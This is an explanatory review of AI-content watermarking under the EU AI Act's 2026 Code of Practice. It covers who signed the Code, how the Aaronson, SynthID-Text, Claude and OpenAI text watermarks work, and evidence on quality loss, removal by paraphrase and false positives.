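WITNESS, a human rights group that works on video evidence, had argued for keeping it. Its *Input to the Second Draft of the Code of Practice* (2026) called the result a "structural gap", because people who download a model and use it informally, including those who set out to spread disinformation, have no duty to mark anything. WITNESS accepted that there were real feasibility problems and proposed sharing the work. Developers would train the mark into the model, people who fine-tune the model would preserve the mark where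 they could, and sites hosting models would make sure it was still there.

This would probably help most with people who aren't trying to deceive anyone. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that many small image services lost the mark somewhere between the developer and the app, and a mark in the weights would be harder to lose by accident. It would do less about WITNESS's main worry, because someone running a disinformation campaign can fine-tune the mark away or use a model released before the rule.

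AI systems under open licenses remain fully subject to Article 50 of the AI Act, according to William Fry's *AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations*. A company that builds a public chatbot on an open model must therefore mark what the chatbot writes. It has to arrange the marking itself and cannot assume that the model will include a watermark, as Cooley's *Second Draft of Code of Practice on Transparency and Watermarking Published* (2026) pointed out. The duty falls on many of the small services that were least likely to mark their output when marking was voluntary.

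### Who signed

By November 18, 2026, 103 organizations had signed the part of the Code on marking and 219 the part on visible labels, according to the European Commission. Some signed both, so the total was 266. Signatories to the marking part include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, as well as Black Forest Labs, which makes open image models.

Companies missing from the list include Adobe, Amazon, Apple, ElevenLabs, Midjourney, Stability AI and xAI, as well as the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek. A company that has not signed the Code must still comply with the law and show in some other way that it does. It may still mark its content. Adobe, for example, was an early adopter of C2PA.

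Alibaba and DeepSeek matter because so many people run their open models. But signing the final Code would have changed less than one might expect, because it would not have required them to put a mark in the weights.

The European Commission has promised that enforcement for companies that sign the Code will focus on whether they keep to it. This should give signatories more certainty and less paperwork, according to the Commission's question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. However, the European Parliament and Council stated in July that signing such a code does not create a presumption that a company complies with the law.

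### The dispute over standards and audits

Some critics who support watermarking object to requiring it before anyone has agreed how good a watermark must be. In *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025), published a year before the final Code, Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday argued that companies have little incentive to build robust marks that outsiders can audit, so a mandate may produce only symbolic compliance. They wanted any mandate to include technical standards, independent audits and enforcement.

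The final Code supports part of this criticism. Bontcheva and colleagues acknowledged that, except for signed metadata, there were no standards yet for making different companies' marks work together. Signatories have until February 2, 2027 to adopt an interim arrangement, such as a shared detector or a public signal in the content that shows which detector to use.

The Code is also vague about quality. Companies must test their marks against cropping, compression, paraphrase, translation, printing and scanning, and against deliberate removal and copying. But the only standard is "low error rates", with no figure given. A company could claim to comply whether its detector wrongly flags one genuine photograph in a hundred or one in a million.

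Until recognized benchmarks exist, companies may test their marks against their own benchmarks, with or without independent experts. Under the March draft, a company that wanted to replace the two layers with a different technique would have had to justify the change with independently verified benchmarks. The June text weakened this requirement and allows documented internal testing for now, subject to review by the authorities.

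The drafters argue that the law requires robustness only "as far as this is technically feasible". It does not require a mark that nobody can remove, which Zhang and colleagues had proved impossible under certain assumptions. Each of the two layers is also a backup for the other in everyday use. When a platform strips the metadata from a picture, the watermark should remain, and when the watermark is too faint to read, the metadata may still be there. A fixed error rate might soon be out of date and would have to suit everything from a paragraph to a feature film.

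This is a good argument for using two layers, but a weaker one for letting companies judge their own results. Someone who runs a picture through a watermark removal tool can easily strip the metadata as well, and an independent test would measure how often that succeeds. Companies could also publish the results of tests they have already run, even without an agreed standard. WITNESS had asked for public summaries of those tests, but the final Code requires companies to give their compliance documents to the authorities on request, not to publish them. Outside researchers can still run their own tests, because the Code gives them free and unlimited use of the detectors.

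## Company adoption and expert judgement in 2026

In 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working at OpenAI, proposed a text watermark that doesn't favor any particular words. When several words would do, a chatbot normally picks one using a random number. Aaronson suggested computing that number from a secret key and the preceding text instead. The choices still look random to readers, but anyone with the key can recompute the numbers and check whether the words match them.

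In this scheme the software gives every token $v$ a random-looking number $r_v$ between 0 and 1, then picks the token with the largest $r_v^{1/p_v}$, where $p_v$ is the probability the model assigned to that token. A token with a probability of 70 percent still wins 70 percent of the time, averaged over all the numbers the key might produce. The detector recomputes the number for each token in the text and calculates

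$$S = \sum_t -\ln(1 - r_t)$$

In text written without the key, each token adds an average of 1 to the score. In watermarked text, when the model was choosing between two equally likely words, it picked the one with the larger number, and that token adds an average of 1.5. When only one word was possible, the token still adds an average of 1. Suppose a quarter of the tokens in a passage were choices between two equally likely words and the rest were forced. A 200-token passage should then score about 225, compared with 200 expected by chance, which is only 1.8 standard deviations too high. An 800-token passage should score about 900 instead of 800, which is 3.5 standard deviations too high.

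OpenAI's text watermark had been ready for about a year by August 2024, but the company was still arguing internally about whether to release it, according to The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught*, which summarized a Wall Street Journal report. Some users had said they would use ChatGPT less if it marked its text. Andrew Ng had predicted in 2023 that the first company to adopt watermarking would lose customers.

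*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) recounts that OpenAI also gave reasons unrelated to revenue. OpenAI said that the watermark was easy to remove and that, at ChatGPT's scale, even a low false-positive rate would wrongly flag a lot of text. It also said detection might affect non-native speakers most, because they rely more on AI for help with writing.

Google adopted watermarking and published its method, SynthID-Text, in *Nature* in 2024. The software draws several candidate tokens using the model's own probabilities and runs them through a knockout tournament, in which a secret key and the preceding tokens decide each match. Google compared users' ratings of about 20 million Gemini responses, some watermarked and some not, and found no significant difference. Nemecek and colleagues point out that Google ran this test itself, published only overall totals,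 and used a setting designed to leave quality unchanged.

### How Claude's watermark works

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that new Claude models would watermark their text worldwide, with no way for users to switch the mark off. Some customers canceled their subscriptions in protest, though Google had been marking Gemini's text for about two years.

Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). If Claude has written "The weather today was cold and", the next word could well be "overcast" or "grey". Normally a random number would settle the choice, but with the watermark, the key and the last few words do. The green-token method would raise the score of whichever word was on the green list, making it more likely than the model's original probability. Claude's method is meant to keep both probabilities the same and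 change only how the software draws between the words.

Like the green-token mark, Claude's mark can be added only where Claude has a choice of what to write. Claude has few such choices in short passages, factual passages or code that has to be exact. If Claude corrects only the grammar of someone's essay, the mark can appear only in the corrections. A translation carries the full mark because Claude chooses every word.

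Nobody outside Anthropic had published a test of Claude's watermark by September, so Nemecek and colleagues tested Google's public version of SynthID-Text on two open models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. Set to flag 1 percent of unmarked text, the detector caught 39 percent of watermarked 200-token prose passages and 56 to 59 percent of 400-token ones. It did barely better than chance on code. The green-token detector had caught 98 percent at 200 tokens, but that watermark alters word choice more. Nemecek and colleagues used a simple average score instead of Google's trained detector, so detection rates for Claude may be higher. Still, a company could watermark every text the EU Code covers and its detector could miss most of the shortest ones.

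A positive result means that Claude was probably involved at some point, but it doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. As with other watermarks, a negative result proves little, and Anthropic's key can't be used to recognize text from another company's model.

Anthropic says the mark carries nothing that identifies a user. That is true of the published method, but Nemecek and colleagues note that a company could give each customer a different key and trace a text to a customer by testing which key matches its watermark. Outsiders cannot check whether a company does this.

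### What companies had released by December 2026

Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models that now watermark text, going back to Claude Opus 3. Six of the older ones may not do so reliably if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words. In August, Anthropic told Business Insider that it would release a free public detector, according to The Next Web's *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* (2026). In December the detector was still in private preview, open to groups such as regulators, journalists, researchers and schools, and to some businesses checking their own Claude output.

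On October 5, OpenAI announced that it would watermark eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in the EU over the following weeks, and let API developers in any country turn on watermarking for some models (Rijo, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, 2026). Only approved researchers and expert organizations can apply to use the detector. OpenAI said it was not making the detector public because it could miss watermarks or give false positives.

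Anthropic said it watermarked text worldwide because it had no durable way to limit the watermark by region. Raschka, who writes technical explanations of language models, found this puzzling, since the software adds the watermark as the model writes and could be limited to EU users. One reader replied that a company can't know where a text will end up. OpenAI evidently decided it could limit the watermark to users in the EU.

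OpenAI's watermark, textGrain, combines features of the green-token method and Aaronson's, according to *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026). Aaronson's method can make a chatbot give nearly the same answer each time someone repeats a question, because the key can settle every choice. To address this, textGrain leaves part of each choice to real chance and limits how much of the choice the watermark can determine. Mistral addresses the same problem with a large set of keys, from which its software secretly picks a few for each request, according to Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on December 2. In Mistral's own tests, its detector caught 91 to 95 percent of watermarked 256-token responses, with a target of wrongly flagging only one unmarked text in a thousand.

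Companies have increasingly chosen Google's SynthID for watermarking images. OpenAI added it to pictures in May 2026 and to audio in July, and anyone can check both with a public tool, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). Google names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao and Nvidia as SynthID partners in Massin's *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (2026). Apple and ElevenLabs had not signed the marking part of the EU's Code by mid-November, so the Code's list of signatories understates how far watermarking has spread.

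Widespread adoption of text watermarks does not mean the companies came to trust them, because Anthropic and OpenAI both said they were complying with EU law. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* still called text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations". OpenAI's use of SynthID on images is better evidence of confidence, because it began before the EU requirement applied and came with a public detector.

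Aaronson was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public still had no effective detectors, as Byrne reported in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (2026).

### Whether watermarks make text worse

The angriest objections to Claude's mark concerned quality. John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, objected as a writer and a user of these tools, not as a watermarking researcher. In *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, he argued that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing, so software that uses a secret key to choose between "bananas" and "pineapple" must sometimes pick the worse word. He was unimpressed by the Gemini test, in which thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01 percent and thumbs-down rates by 0.02 percent, because hardly anyone would give an answer a thumbs-down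 over such a word choice.

Gruber is right about the thumbs. His main argument is weaker, because it assumes that an unmarked chatbot would have picked the best word. Chatbots normally choose among the plausible words at random, and taking the random number from a key should not make the average choice worse. The objection fits the green-token method better, and Gruber's post describes Claude's watermark as if it worked that way. The objection also partly applies when a developer sets a model to always take its top choice, because the software must then override that choice or leave no mark.

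Two co-chairs of the EU Code's drafting replied to the critics. Kalina Bontcheva, a professor of text analytics at the University of Sheffield, said that quality suffers only in very short texts, and that the drafters had discussed the 200-token threshold with major AI companies. Dino Pedreschi, a computer scientist at the University of Pisa, agreed, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (2026). Both know the subject well, but they were also defending their own work.

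The test by Nemecek and colleagues is better evidence than either side offered. They had two open models each answer 500 questions with the watermark, without it, and without it again using different random numbers. The watermark changed the prose no more than the new random numbers did. An AI judge that didn't know which answer was marked called most pairs a tie. Overall, the marked answers had a win rate of 50.1 percent for one model and 51.5 percent for the other, where 50 percent would mean no preference.

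On coding tasks, one model's programs passed their tests about equally often with and without the watermark (61.8 and 61.4 percent), but the other's pass rate fell from 63.8 to 60.7 percent. The new random numbers caused no comparable drop. Watermarking may therefore make some models slightly worse at code, though by much less than the critics feared. The results can't establish whether it affects the quality of Claude's answers, because Anthropic has not released matching answers with and without the watermark.

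### How easily people can remove them

A month before the EU rules took effect, the software engineer and blogger Sean Goedecke argued in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove* (2026) that anyone could remove a text watermark. He reasoned that text, unlike an image, has no visual noise in which to hide a pattern, so the watermark has to be in the choice of words, and a weak model that doesn't watermark its output can erase it by rewording the text. He expected a free public detector to make this even easier, because people could keep changing a text until the detector found nothing. This is a drawback of the public access that Aaronson wants.

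OpenAI's own results support much of Goedecke's case. Replacing 10 percent of the words in a 400-token text with synonyms cut detection from 92 to 66 percent, and replacing 25 percent cut it to 17 percent, as Fan Xiaoli (2026) reported in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, an article in the newspaper China Science Daily. Anthropic says light editing probably won't completely remove Claude's mark, but has published no comparable figures. Raschka adds that someone who doesn't know which words carry the mark has to change many of them, which may make the text worse.

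Nemecek and colleagues report that within a week of Anthropic's announcement, a tool said to remove Claude's watermark had received more than ten thousand endorsements on the code-sharing site GitHub, though nobody had published evidence that it worked.

Lilian Edwards, a scholar of internet law at the University of Glasgow who also runs a consultancy, did not think removal tools would defeat the EU's rule. In *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think* (2026), she argued that most people never bother with such tools, so marks would probably keep working in ordinary consumer and commercial use. Like the Code's drafters, she thought a mark people can remove could still comply with the law. But she doubted that duties to mark AI content were worth much, and compared them with failed attempts to make spammers label their messages.

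Goedecke and Edwards mostly agree about the technology. They differ over whether a mark that a determined person can remove is still useful, much as Feizi and Goldstein did in 2023. OpenAI's figures weaken Edwards's argument somewhat, because people who aren't trying to hide their use of a chatbot also edit its output. The mark should last best in text that people paste unchanged, such as routine emails and mass-produced web pages.

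### What a detected mark means

Anda Bologa, a technology policy researcher at the think tank CEPA, worries more about marks that detectors do find. She imagines an analyst who isn't a native English speaker and spends a week researching a subject and building an argument, then asks a chatbot to make the prose sound natural. The chatbot may end up choosing every word. Even a perfectly accurate detector could show only that AI was involved, not who did the thinking, so an employer might still conclude that the analyst had cheated.

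Xiang Li, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania and first author of the textGrain paper, makes a similar point about his own method. He told Fan that a watermark is a lead for checking where a text came from, but can't show how much of it a person wrote. Li and Anthropic have methods or products to promote, so their admissions about what a watermark can't prove are more persuasive than their claims about quality.

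Detection errors make the result even harder to interpret. Suppose a university checks 10,000 exam answers of 400 tokens each, and ChatGPT wrote 1,000 of them. At a 1 percent false-positive rate, the detector wrongly flags 90 of the other 9,000. If students hand in ChatGPT's text unedited, the detector correctly flags 920 answers at OpenAI's 92 percent detection rate, so about one flagged answer in eleven is a false alarm. If they first replace a quarter of the words, the detector correctly flags only 170, and more than a third of the flagged answers are false alarms.

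Edwards also fears that online platforms will start treating a mark, or its absence, as a sign that content is deceptive or unlawful. She writes that a UK parliamentary briefing earlier in 2026 found that no major platform was yet filtering content this way.

### What expert reviews concluded

In May, the European Commission (2026) published a study that assessed text-marking techniques against five criteria: the AI Act's four requirements for marks, and how easily people can check a mark and understand the result. The study called existing techniques "promising".

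Nemecek and colleagues were more critical of the companies than of the technology. Their main complaint was that outsiders could not check what Anthropic and Google said about their own systems. A company might, for example, switch the mark off for code and other predictable text without telling anyone. On the technology, they concluded that published research contradicts both the claim that these marks are easy to remove and the claim that nobody can escape them, because the marks mostly survive light edits but not a thorough paraphrase. OpenAI's synonym test, published the following month, suggests that the marks survive only very light edits.

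Some of the missing evidence would be easy to supply. A company can produce matching texts with and without the mark by changing a setting, and its detector already calculates a score before reducing it to a verdict. Nemecek and colleagues want companies to release these texts and scores, along with the settings they use. They also call for independent audits of the secret keys, an agreed way of testing watermarks, and detectors that work across companies. Two of the three researchers had argued for standards and audits before Anthropic's launch, so their conclusion is unsurprising, but it doesn't depend on believing that watermarks work badly.
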